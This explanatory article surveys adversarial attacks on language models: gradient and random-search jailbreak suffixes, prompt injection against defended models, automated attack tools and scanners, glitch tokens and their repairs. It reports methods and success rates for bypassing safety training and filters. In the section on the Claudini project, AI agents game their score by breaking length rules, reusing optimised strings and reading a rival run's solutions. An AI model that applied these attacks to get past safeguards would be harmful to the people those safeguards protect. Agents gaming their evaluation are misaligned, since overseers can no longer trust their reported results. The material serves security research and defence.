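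On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to find it, while separate searches for each of 100 requests succeeded only 56% of the time. This is surprising because a suffix that works on many requests should be harder to find than one that works on a single request. However, the joint search uses more computation, and a suffix that works on several requests is probably a good starting point for the next. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different numbers of requests.

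The same approach can find strings that leak text from the context window. Geiping and colleagues optimized the string on batches of 16 system prompts, with each prompt as its own target output. Because the secret text kept changing, the string had to make the model copy whatever was there and couldn't succeed by containing the text itself.

### Searching without gradients

Some companies show the probabilities of a closed model's most likely next tokens, which can be enough to guide a search. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used a simple method called random search. They put each request into a prompt they had written by hand and added a suffix of 25 tokens. The algorithm changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random. If the change makes the model more likely to start its reply with a chosen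 word, usually "Sure", the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it undoes the change.

They allowed up to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts, though one start was usually enough. For harder requests, they began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest score for harmfulness:

| Model | Written prompt only | With random search | With random search from an earlier suffix |
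|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gradients are evidently not essential. But the table doesn't show how well random search works by itself, because every result includes the written prompt. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, that prompt reached 100% without any search.

Random search does much worse when a string has to contain particular tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this in a competition to recover planted triggers from five poisoned copies of Llama 2 7B, where trying random tokens from the whole vocabulary was too inefficient. All five copies came from the same original model, so the researchers looked for tokens whose embeddings differed unusually between copies, a sign that the poisoned training had used them often. For four of the models, this cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62.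 That reduced the number of possible five-token triggers from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion, which made random search practical. The researchers won the competition, although the triggers they found were weaker overall than the real ones.

On closed models, the search has to work with less reliable probabilities. OpenAI's interface for developers showed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but a suitable prompt could usually get the target word into that list. A bigger difficulty was that the probabilities changed even when the query didn't. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with its settings fixed to remove randomness, the probability of the top token still varied between roughly 52% and 58%. This variation would hide the effect of a swap that raised the probability by one percentage point. Random search nevertheless raised the success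 rate from 28% to 96% on GPT-4 Turbo and, with a different prompt, from 72% to 100% on GPT-4o. Both are older models, from 2023 and 2024.

A company can make such searches harder by changing what it reveals. Two earlier attacks used a setting that let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported probabilities, and those attacks stopped working.

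An attacker who sees only text loses most of the signal. Suppose a swap raises the chance of an answer from 0.001% to 0.1%. If the attacker can see probabilities, they see the logarithm rise from −11.5 to −6.9 and keep the swap. With text alone, they almost certainly see a refusal both times, and would need about 1,000 replies from the better string to expect even one answer. They would then have to repeat this for the next swap.

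Anthropic didn't show probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run their search on them. Instead, they tried suffixes found on GPT-4, which worked on some Claude models and failed completely on others. They also used a feature that let developers write the beginning of Claude's reply. This made the search unnecessary, because they could type the opening themselves instead of finding a suffix that made the model produce it.

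### Changing which swaps come first

GCG is now several years old, and researchers (and, in the *Claudini* project, AI agents) keep modifying it. Xu and colleagues argue that it confuses two things when it ranks tokens: whether a swap goes in the right direction and how far it goes. The predicted change depends on both:

predicted change = −(length of gradient) × (length of jump) × cos(angle)

The angle here is between the jump and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If we add token C at (4, 4) to the earlier example, its predicted change is −2.5, which beats A's −1.5, but only because C is farther away. The jump to C has a length of 5 and is 63 degrees from the direction of fastest decrease, while the jump to A has a length of 1.4 and is only 18 degrees from it. The slope can change more over a longer jump.

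TAO-Attack first shortlists the tokens with the smallest angles. It then picks from that list at random, favouring those with the largest predicted fall in loss. In a test on Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620.

A new loss made a much bigger difference. Xu and colleagues also penalise the refusals that often follow an agreeable opening:

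loss = −log p(opening) + 0.2 × log p(refusal | opening)

The second term gets smaller as the refusal becomes less likely, which steers the search away from the refusal. The success rate rose from 65% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell to 261. The penalty may not account for all of that gain, because the researchers removed an older kind of target text at the same time. Once the model produces the opening, a further loss penalises harmless continuations, which brought the average down to 243 steps.

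Xu and colleagues also compared the full TAO-Attack method with I-GCG, a stronger version of GCG from 2025, using the same starting suffix for both. On Llama 2 7B, TAO-Attack succeeded 92% of the time and took 305 steps on average, while I-GCG succeeded 68% of the time and took 604. Each TAO-Attack step takes longer, at 6.1 to 7.1 seconds against 5.7 for I-GCG. Even at 7.1 seconds per step, the average search would take about 36 minutes, compared with 57 for I-GCG.

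### Where the tokens go

GCG puts its tokens at the end of the request, mostly by convention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested it with the tokens at the beginning, on 100 requests and five models. This raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5 7B but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral 7B. On the other three models, putting the tokens at the end worked slightly better.

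They also moved finished strings from one end of the request to the other. On Vicuna, strings optimised for the beginning worked on 83% of requests when placed there, and on 99% when success in either position counted. Some of that increase comes from having two tries instead of one, but a test that places the string in only one position can still miss successful attacks.

Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, considered every gap between a request's tokens as a place to insert adversarial tokens. In a pilot study with 50 requests, they put five adversarial tokens into each gap in turn and ran GCG for 100 steps on Llama 2 7B. The end of the request was never the best place. This shows that the end has no special advantage, but it is only weak evidence that the end is worse than other places, because if a request had 15 gaps, chance alone would make the end the best only about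 three times in 50.

Running a search for every gap would take far too long, so SlotGCG estimates which gaps are promising. It puts a test token in each gap, runs the model once, and measures attention, the weight that the model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. SlotGCG then puts more of the adversarial tokens in the gaps whose test tokens get more attention from the end of the chat template, and GCG runs as usual. Choosing the gaps this way adds about 200 milliseconds.

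Across six open models, the average success rate rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, and the average number of steps in successful attacks fell from 72.6 to 28.6. Nearly all of the increase in success rate came from three Llama models. On Llama 2 7B, for example, the rate rose from 52% to 80%. It didn't change on Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5. Spreading the tokens out didn't make them look more like normal text, and a filter for improbable text blocked every attack.

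Attention may be a useful guide to where to put the adversarial tokens without being the reason some positions work better. Jeong and colleagues found that gaps with more attention tended to reach a lower loss. But Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful attacks with the string at the beginning, the model gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens in most layers.

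## What do the automated attack tools do, and how good are they?

Attack tools differ mainly in which part of the work they automate. Some run a search such as GCG and return a string, some use a language model to write attacks, and some replay known attacks. More recently, researchers have had AI agents write new search algorithms.

| Tool | Input | Access to the target | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
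| Optimiser | A request and a target text | Usually weights | One string | Measuring how robust an open model is |
| String generator | A request | Text only, once trained | Hundreds of strings | Testing many requests quickly |
| Attacker model | A goal, and feedback on each try | Text only, often with a score | Readable messages | Testing closed chatbots and agents |
| Scanner | A connection to the system | Text only | A report of failures | Routine checks by developers |
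| Research agent | Existing algorithms and a scoring program | Weights | A new optimiser | Testing defences against stronger attacks |

### Optimisers

Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG* is a small, free library for running GCG. The user supplies an open model, its tokeniser, a message and a target text, and the library returns the string with the lowest loss it found. By default it runs 250 steps, half as many as Zou and colleagues used, and discards strings whose tokens change when converted to text and back. It can also use a small model such as GPT-2 to filter candidates before the main model tests them. This made the search up to 2.9 times faster in Gray Swan AI's tests, compared with 5.6 times in the paper that introduced the idea.

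The library seems to get little maintenance. DepScope's *nanogcg* page lists version 0.3.0, a last update in February 2025 and 240 downloads a week.

Bugs in these tools can make attacks look weaker than they are. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a newer toolkit, reports mistakes in how existing tools filter tokens, apply chat templates and generate replies in batches. Fixing the mistakes raised success rates by up to 28%, with no change to the attack algorithms. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust unless someone has checked the software.

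GCG also works on newer and larger models than Llama 2 7B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, although the attacks succeeded less often than on smaller models.

### Models that generate strings

GCG tests many thousands of strings for a request and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, kept them all and tried each one on the model. On 30 requests to Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate from 20% to 77%. Each request that succeeded had about 12,000 working strings on average. A string with a low total loss can still fail if most of that loss falls on the first token, because the model may then open with a refusal and keep refusing.

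Liao and Sun trained another copy of Llama 2 7B, called AmpleGCG, on the working strings so that it could write new ones. It produces 200 strings for a request in about four seconds. At least one of the 200 strings worked for 99 of 100 new requests to Llama 2, while a single universal suffix from GCG worked for 39.

In that comparison, AmpleGCG got 200 tries and GCG got one. When Liao and Sun tried 257 strings saved from the universal GCG search, the success rate was 94%, against 99% for 257 strings from AmpleGCG. AmpleGCG's bigger advantage is speed: it took 7 minutes for all 100 requests, while GCG took 6 hours. The 7 minutes don't include collecting the training strings, which required white-box access and many GCG runs.

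Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained a model on about 100 times as many strings, selected with a stricter classifier. They found that a model that had already learned ordinary language wrote more effective gibberish than one trained from scratch, succeeding on 96% of requests in an early test, compared with 74%.

They also tried the strings on closed models, using 200 per request, and counted a success only if two judges agreed. The strings worked on 96% of 50 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 12% for GPT-4 and 18% for GPT-4o. Adding an agreeable phrase after each string raised the GPT-4 figure to 22%. The strings worked on 10 of 520 requests to Llama 2 with the circuit-breaker defence.

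### Language models that write attacks

An attacker model sends the target model a message, receives the reply or a score, and revises the message. It doesn't need the target's weights, so it can attack a closed chatbot. In Deep and colleagues' tests, AI attackers extracted secrets from system prompts this way.

Nasr and colleagues built two such attackers. One keeps a database of promising attempts and shows some of them to a language model, which proposes a new version. A second model scores the result and comments on it. The other attacker is trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It gets 160 tries at each task, in 32 sessions of five.

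The attacker model may refuse to write an attack because of its own safety training, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a significant obstacle. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem in their reinforcement-learning attack by using a model with no safety training. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* also reports that finding a single injection that works across many tasks takes a more capable attacker than finding one for a single task.

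### Scanners

A scanner runs a large collection of attacks against a system and reports which ones worked. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0, which was current in December 2026. Each probe sends prompts designed to cause a particular failure, and separate programs called detectors check the replies. Some probes try to make a model recite training data or reveal its system prompt. A tester can run garak on a model on their own computer, a commercial model or a complete application.

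By default, the scanner garak collects five replies to each prompt. If an attack works 1% of the time, all five will look safe in about 95% of tests. A clean report therefore shows only that garak's detectors found no failure in a small sample of replies to the attacks it tried.

Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1, combines a scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework for building new tests, and can run attacks that adapt over several messages. Microsoft uses it in the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications (Microsoft, 2025). According to the consultancy page Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026 with some techniques taken from garak, and PyRIT had about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September. Downloads are a poor measure of user numbers, but nanoGCG has only 240 a week, which suggests that far more people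 scan systems than optimise strings.

The categories are starting to overlap. Garak now includes adaptive probes as well as fixed prompts, so it can do some of what an attacker model does.

### Claudini

In the *Claudini* project, an AI agent writes the search algorithm itself. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 earlier methods, including GCG, TAO-Attack and SlotGCG, and asked it to beat them. The agent repeats five steps:

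1. Read the existing methods and their results.
2. Propose a new optimiser.
3. Write it as a program.
4. Run it on a set of targets with a fixed compute budget.
5. Check the loss and start again.

The budget limits the number of arithmetic operations in each attack, so a method can't do better just by running longer. The limit in the main experiments was 10¹⁷ operations, about as many as 500 steps of GCG take on a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the best programs on targets the agent hadn't seen.

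They attacked two models that developers had built for security:

| Model | Test | Best earlier method | Best method from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 harmful requests | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 prompt injections | 82% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight filter from OpenAI that reasons about a message using a safety policy, then labels the message safe or unsafe. The attack added 30 tokens to requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its target output had the filter skip its reasoning and label the request safe. Success didn't produce any harmful information, because an attacker would still have to get an answer from the model behind the filter.

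Meta-SecAlign-70B is a Llama 3 model with extra training against prompt injection. Its chat template has a separate role for untrusted text. The researchers put an injection there that combined 20 optimised tokens with a plain instruction to print one particular word. They counted the attack as successful if the model printed the word instead of doing the user's task.

The agents had developed these injection methods on other models, using random targets. The researchers reused only the algorithm, running it on Meta-SecAlign with that model's gradients to find the strings. They also fed the tokens in directly, so an attacker who had to put the string on a web page might succeed less than 100% of the time.

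The margin over earlier methods depends heavily on how well those methods perform, and they look much stronger in the paper's revised results. A previous version reported a 40% attack success rate on GPT-OSS-Safeguard, compared with at most 10% for earlier methods, and 100% on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 56%.

### Why the agents practised on random targets

A jailbreak can improve without a better search. The attacker might target a better opening for the model's reply, add a persuasive prompt or exploit a lenient judge. A target of ten random tokens removes those advantages because it has no meaning to exploit, there is no refusal to get around, and the loss measures success directly.

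The researchers therefore removed the parts of earlier methods that were specific to jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals. As a result, the test compares optimisers fairly but is a poor way to rank complete attacks. For example, the REINFORCE version of GCG came near the bottom, although it easily beat ordinary GCG in Geisler and colleagues' jailbreak tests. Its main advantage was a better objective, which the random-target test doesn't use.

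The agent ran 100 experiments, starting on Qwen2.5 7B and moving to Llama 2 7B and then Gemma 7B as progress slowed. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the earlier methods on Qwen with Optuna, a program that automatically tries different settings. Optuna ran 100 trials per method, or 2,500 in total.

One of the agent's two best methods, version 82, had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. The results for each model are less even. These are the losses on new random targets, where lower is better:

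| Model | GCG, default settings | Best earlier method for that model | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The third column is a demanding comparison because the winner is chosen separately for each model. Version 82 did slightly worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2 7B, a model the agent had used in development. Most of version 82's advantage came from Qwen and Llama 3.

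### Recombination, tuning and the library

The agents mostly combined parts of earlier methods and adjusted the settings, and they invented little that was fundamentally new. Most of the versions they wrote changed only settings.

Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently added the same technique from I-GCG to ADC, a 2024 method. ADC gives each position in the string a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single token. The weights can change gradually, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps. ADC then narrows each mixture towards one token. The I-GCG technique reduces the gradient passing through certain parts of the model. The agents also chose different settings.

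The best method against GPT-OSS-Safeguard was closer to GCG. This method tests combinations of several promising swaps as well as single swaps. It also occasionally changes a few tokens of its best string at random and restarts the search from there, which can help when no single swap lowers the loss.

Opus 4.6 did much better with access to the library of earlier methods, reducing the loss on Qwen's development targets to 0.12. When given only GCG, it reached a loss of 2.12, worse than the 1.70 that Optuna got by tuning the best earlier method. *Claudini*'s pseudocode averages the loss over the tokens in the target, so 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 89% per token, and 2.12 to about 12%. For a ten-token target, the chance of getting the whole text would be roughly 30% at the lower loss and less than one in a billion at the higher.

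The choice of agent mattered too. On new targets for Qwen, Kimi K2.6 reached a loss of 0.24 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. The tuned earlier method reached 2.45. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than that, at 2.10, and GLM 5.1 did worse, at 3.64.

Each of these runs used five data-centre GPUs and an ordinary subscription, so they didn't require a large laboratory. The subscription cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for Codex and $20 for the software that ran Kimi. The final tests used additional GPUs.

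### How the agents gamed the score

In its first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It made the string longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and started new runs from strings that earlier runs had optimised. The loss on the development request fell from about 1.19 to 0.03, but these changes didn't help on new requests.

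While working in Codex with only GCG as a starting point, GPT-5.5 found that a competing Claude run was using the same GPUs. It read Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped GPT-5.5's run and restarted it from an earlier point.

Testing on unseen targets exposes some of this behaviour, such as reusing an old string, but not all of it. GPT-5.5's earlier trick of copying the random target into its own input also worked on new targets, achieving the lowest loss in the comparison, 0.04. A person had to recognise that this result did not measure the optimiser's quality. On Meta-SecAlign, where the trick was less useful, the version using it did worse than the tuned earlier methods.

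### Are gradient attacks reliable?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommended searching in plain text instead. They argued that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and said existing automated attacks were slow and expensive and needed extensive tuning.

Their own experiments are a limited test of that judgement, because they used GCG against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and their reinforcement-learning attack reached 98%.

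*Claudini* suggests that part of the unreliability comes from poor tuning. Using Optuna to change only GCG's settings reduced its average loss on random targets from 4.43 to 3.26. The bugs that *AdversariaLLM* fixed also suggest that some of the unreliability is avoidable. But the need for so much tuning also supports Nasr and colleagues' complaint, because someone who downloads GCG and runs it once may badly underestimate an attacker.

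Both approaches broke Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' text search succeeded in 96% of their tests, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. *Claudini* succeeded in 100% of its tests, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the tasks and compute limits differed. Nasr and colleagues had to make an agent carry out an attacker's task, and they deliberately didn't limit their compute. *Claudini* only had to make the model print one word, but had a strict compute budget.

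There is also some doubt about whether the gradient helps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* compared GCG with a version that chose replacement tokens at random, and the random version did about as well, and sometimes better, on a Qwen model. The paper cites similar results for RAILS, a jailbreak method that doesn't use gradients. But in *Claudini*'s random-target test, GCG reached a lower average loss than RAILS (4.4 versus 13.0).

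These results can be consistent if gradients help more with some targets than others. Many different strings may persuade an agent to follow an injected instruction, so random changes have a fair chance of finding one. Far fewer strings will produce ten particular unrelated tokens, and a search without gradients may use up its budget before it finds one. These experiments did not test that explanation directly, but if it is correct, the random-target test would exaggerate how much gradients help in ordinary attacks.

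The evidence on closed models is more direct for text search. Nasr and colleagues got past Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, more than 90% of the time when it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, their attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user might not be able to see. They ran these tests in 2025, and the result may not hold for later closed models.

*Claudini*'s algorithms need the target model's gradients, and the paper limits its claims to that setting, so it doesn't show that its strings work on closed models. AmpleGCG-Plus offers some older evidence that strings found on open models can transfer to closed ones, but its low success rates on GPT-4 and GPT-4o are a reason not to assume they will.

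A closed service could still be exposed if it uses an open-weight filter. For example, an attacker could download GPT-OSS-Safeguard, optimise a string against it and send that string to the service. This would be more likely to work if the attacker knew the service's safety policy and the string survived being written out as text. The attacker would also have to get past any other protections the service had.

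## Why do some single tokens break a model?

Searching for an adversarial string can take thousands of tries, but some single tokens can make a model fail without any search. In early 2023, ChatGPT couldn't repeat the username " SolidGoldMagikarp" when a user asked it to, and wrote "distribute" instead.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding the name by accident. They grouped the embeddings of GPT models' tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre, expecting it to be related to the others in the cluster. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up, many of them close to the centre of the entire vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

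They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, with randomness turned off. It repeated all but a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 that it couldn't repeat. About 241 of these were mostly parts of words that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which it repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so got much stranger replies from GPT-3, including "I can't hear you", unrelated words, nonsense spellings and insults ("You're a jerk"). Some replies changed from one run to the next, even without randomness.

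One of GPT-3's replies was "You are not authorized to access this information." Rumbelow and Watkins saw it as another kind of evasion, and their tests gave no evidence that the reply referred to any real information.

Several of the names belonged to members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post, so the most active members' usernames appeared very often. Other tokens came from an online shop's code, video game log files and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, although an older GPT-3 model still behaved strangely.

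### How a vocabulary gets a token the model never learns

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from one body of text and trained the models on another, more carefully selected one. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the text used to build the tokeniser contains "zogcat", a made-up username, six times and the word "cat" four times. Byte pair encoding would then merge the letters as follows, with ties going to the pair that comes first:

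| Step | Most common pair | New token | The username is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + a (10 times) | ca | z, o, g, ca, t |
| 2 | ca + t (10 times) | cat | z, o, g, cat |
| 3 | z + o (6 times) | zo | zo, g, cat |
| 4 | zo + g (6 times) | zog | zog, cat |
| 5 | zog + cat (6 times) | zogcat | zogcat |

All five new tokens stay in the vocabulary. If the developer then leaves the forum out of the model's training text, that text will contain "cat" often and perhaps "zo" in "zoo", but never "zog" or "zogcat". When a user types the username, the tokeniser turns it into the single token "zogcat". The model receives one embedding that never appeared in its training, and not the letters, so it can't use what it learned about cats.

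The real vocabulary has the same pattern. GPT-2's tokeniser numbers tokens in the order it created them. "GoldMagikarp" is number 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453, so the tokeniser created the fragment first and kept it after creating the full name.

Each embedding starts as random numbers, which training adjusts. In many models, a token's input embedding only gets a useful adjustment when the token appears in the training text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. For a token that never appears, this may be the only change:

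length after n steps = starting length × (1 − d)ⁿ

If each step shrinks the embedding by 0.001%, less than 1% of its length remains after 500,000 steps. The rest of the model has learned to process the embeddings of familiar tokens but has learned no particular response to this one.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They counted under-trained tokens in 24 open models, some of which had borrowed another model's tokeniser:

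| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the same dataset as the model | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Adapted from GPT-NeoX | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 |
| Phi-2 | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 |

The models also differ in size and training, so the tokeniser may not explain the whole difference. But the models with borrowed tokenisers consistently did worse. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

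### Finding the tokens

Land and Bartolo use a model's weights to look for under-trained tokens. Most of the models they tested have separate embedding tables for input and output tokens. An input embedding with a very small norm suggests that its token is under-trained, because weight decay shrinks embeddings that training never uses.

GPT-2 and some other models use one table for both purposes, so length is less informative. At every training step, the model learns to make wrong next tokens less likely. A token that never appears is always wrong, so training pushes all such tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the embeddings of tokens that are known to be unused, such as blank entries reserved for later, and measure how closely each token points the same way:

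distance = 1 − cos(angle between the token's embedding and that average)

A distance near zero suggests an under-trained token. The shared direction may also explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange tokens bunched together.

Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three very repetitive prompts that would lead a model to copy almost any normal token. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it less than a 1% probability on all three prompts. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the measurements closely matched how often each token had appeared in training. Testing all 49,575 tokens found 191 under-trained ones, and 175 of these were among the 993 most suspicious, so the shortlist misses few.

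Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, Land and Bartolo traced several to a single document that demonstrated very long variable names. Several others came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game, which included words in Swiss German dialects.

Other methods test the model's behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and collected 7,895 of them from three tokenisers with 182,517 tokens in total. Glitch tokens tend to cluster, so their tool, GlitchHunter, doesn't need to test every token. It groups tokens with similar embeddings, tests the groups, and regroups the tokens from those that contain glitches, until the groups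 stop changing. This took 73% fewer queries than testing every token, and found 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure for GlitchHunter, 27% on five models, compared with 64% for its own tool. That tool tests a tenth of the vocabulary, trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity for those tokens, and uses the classifier to pick out suspected glitch tokens among the rest. A newer tool, GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026), uses gradients to search for tokens that a model can't repeat.

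### Rare tokens and awkward tokens

The number of glitch tokens in a model depends enormously on the test. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues on ten newer models. Their counts and Zhang and colleagues' are far higher than Land and Bartolo's:

| Model | Study | A token counts if the model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
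| Llama 2 7B | Land and Bartolo | Gives it under 1% probability in repetitive prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 2 7B | Zhang and colleagues | Fails to repeat it on request | 6,425 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | Land and Bartolo | Gives it under 1% probability in repetitive prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 | 17% |

A fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary is unlikely to have been missing from its training text. The broader tests also catch ordinary tokens that a model handles badly for other reasons, and many of the failures are probably closer to "ysics" than to " SolidGoldMagikarp". Li and colleagues' list includes the common German word "wurden", which Llama 2 13B changed to "werden", and an offensive word that GPT-4 refused to repeat. They also found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in popular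 chatbot datasets, which would be surprising if the tokens were rare.

With the broader test, Tang and colleagues found failures on 11.9% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B, 13.8% in Gemma 4 31B and 15.8% in DeepSeek-VL2. These failures can cause practical problems. One model correctly described an icon library when its name was written as two words, but described a game about building forts when the space was missing. Across five models, 71% of sampled failing tokens also caused a mistake in at least one of three more realistic tasks, such as copying a whole sentence. The sample didn't include normal tokens, so some of those mistakes may be unrelated to glitches.

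The evidence for the newest closed models is weaker. For reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite only two forum posts and a bug report. Land and Bartolo tested older closed models by asking them to reformat a list without changing its entries. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed on many of the suspicious tokens. Claude 2.1 failed on some, but the Claude 3 models didn't fail on any of the tokens they tried.

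### Repairs and what they cost

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can fix the problem, because the tokeniser then leaves the text in smaller pieces, but it can also break other tokens that depend on that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token by the broad test, but the tokeniser also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges for every glitch token in Llama 3.1 8B, they fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

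A developer could also train the model further. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 45% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing. The share of coding problems it solved on the first try fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Every training example taught the same task, so a more varied dataset might do less damage.

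GlitchProber changes a model's internal activity while the model runs. It finds neurons that are active for nearly all normal tokens and neurons that are never active for them. When a glitch token appears, it strengthens the first group and weakens the second. In Llama 2, it does this only in layers 19 to 28 of 32. This repaired half of the glitch tokens across five models, and Llama 2's exam score fell only to 42%.

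Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch leaves both the model and the tokeniser unchanged. For each glitch token, it looks for a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same text. In the earlier example, it might replace "zogcat" with "z", "o", "g" and "cat". It tries up to eight promising sequences on the model and saves the best one if it passes further tests. After that, the software only has to look up each incoming token in a table. Tang and colleagues compared it with three repairs that change the model's internals, on the same ten models:

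| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Average preparation time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 25% | 2.2 hours | About 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 71% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so it can't break them. But it needs a new table whenever the model's weights change, and about 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative spelling. The 85% figure may also overstate how well it works, because smaller pieces make a word easier to spell and count even if the model had learned the original token well. On the more realistic tasks, which are a better test, GlitchPatch raised accuracy from 45% to 68%.

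Developers who haven't trained their model yet can prevent the problem more easily. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokeniser from text that resembles the model's training data, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

### Do glitch tokens release secrets?

There is plenty of evidence that glitch tokens disrupt a model's output, for example by making it produce a wrong word or an insult, but very little that they make it release protected information.

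The closest evidence concerns refusals. Tang and colleagues gave three models 1,000 harmful requests each, with a glitch token in every request, and a language model judged 23.4% of the replies unsafe. With GlitchPatch, the figure fell to 6.1%. They didn't test the same requests without glitch tokens, so it isn't clear how many would have succeeded anyway. However, GlitchPatch keeps the wording and changes only how the model receives it, so the drop suggests that the glitch tokens weakened the refusals. GlitchEdit, which works differently, reduced the figure to 8.8%.

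An unsafe reply may contain no accurate hazardous knowledge. Tang and colleagues also didn't test whether glitch tokens release system prompts or memorised text. Researchers could test for system prompt leaks directly by putting a random code in the system prompt and sending the same requests with a glitch token, with an ordinary token in its place, and with the glitch token split into normal pieces. If the model leaked the code more often with the intact glitch token than in the other two versions, the token would be the likely cause.

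Land and Bartolo also warn that attackers could use under-trained tokens to get around a model's safeguards, but they didn't test this. They note that several of Llama 2's under-trained tokens had appeared in Geiping and colleagues' adversarial strings, although the search that produced the strings wasn't set up to look for them. The special tokens in a chat template can also draw out training data, but they appear constantly in a chat model's training, so this is a different weakness.

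Glitch tokens can reveal where a model came from. A leaked early version of Mistral's "medium" model suggested that the company might have built the model on Llama 2 70B. Land and Bartolo found that the "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models, which supports that possibility.

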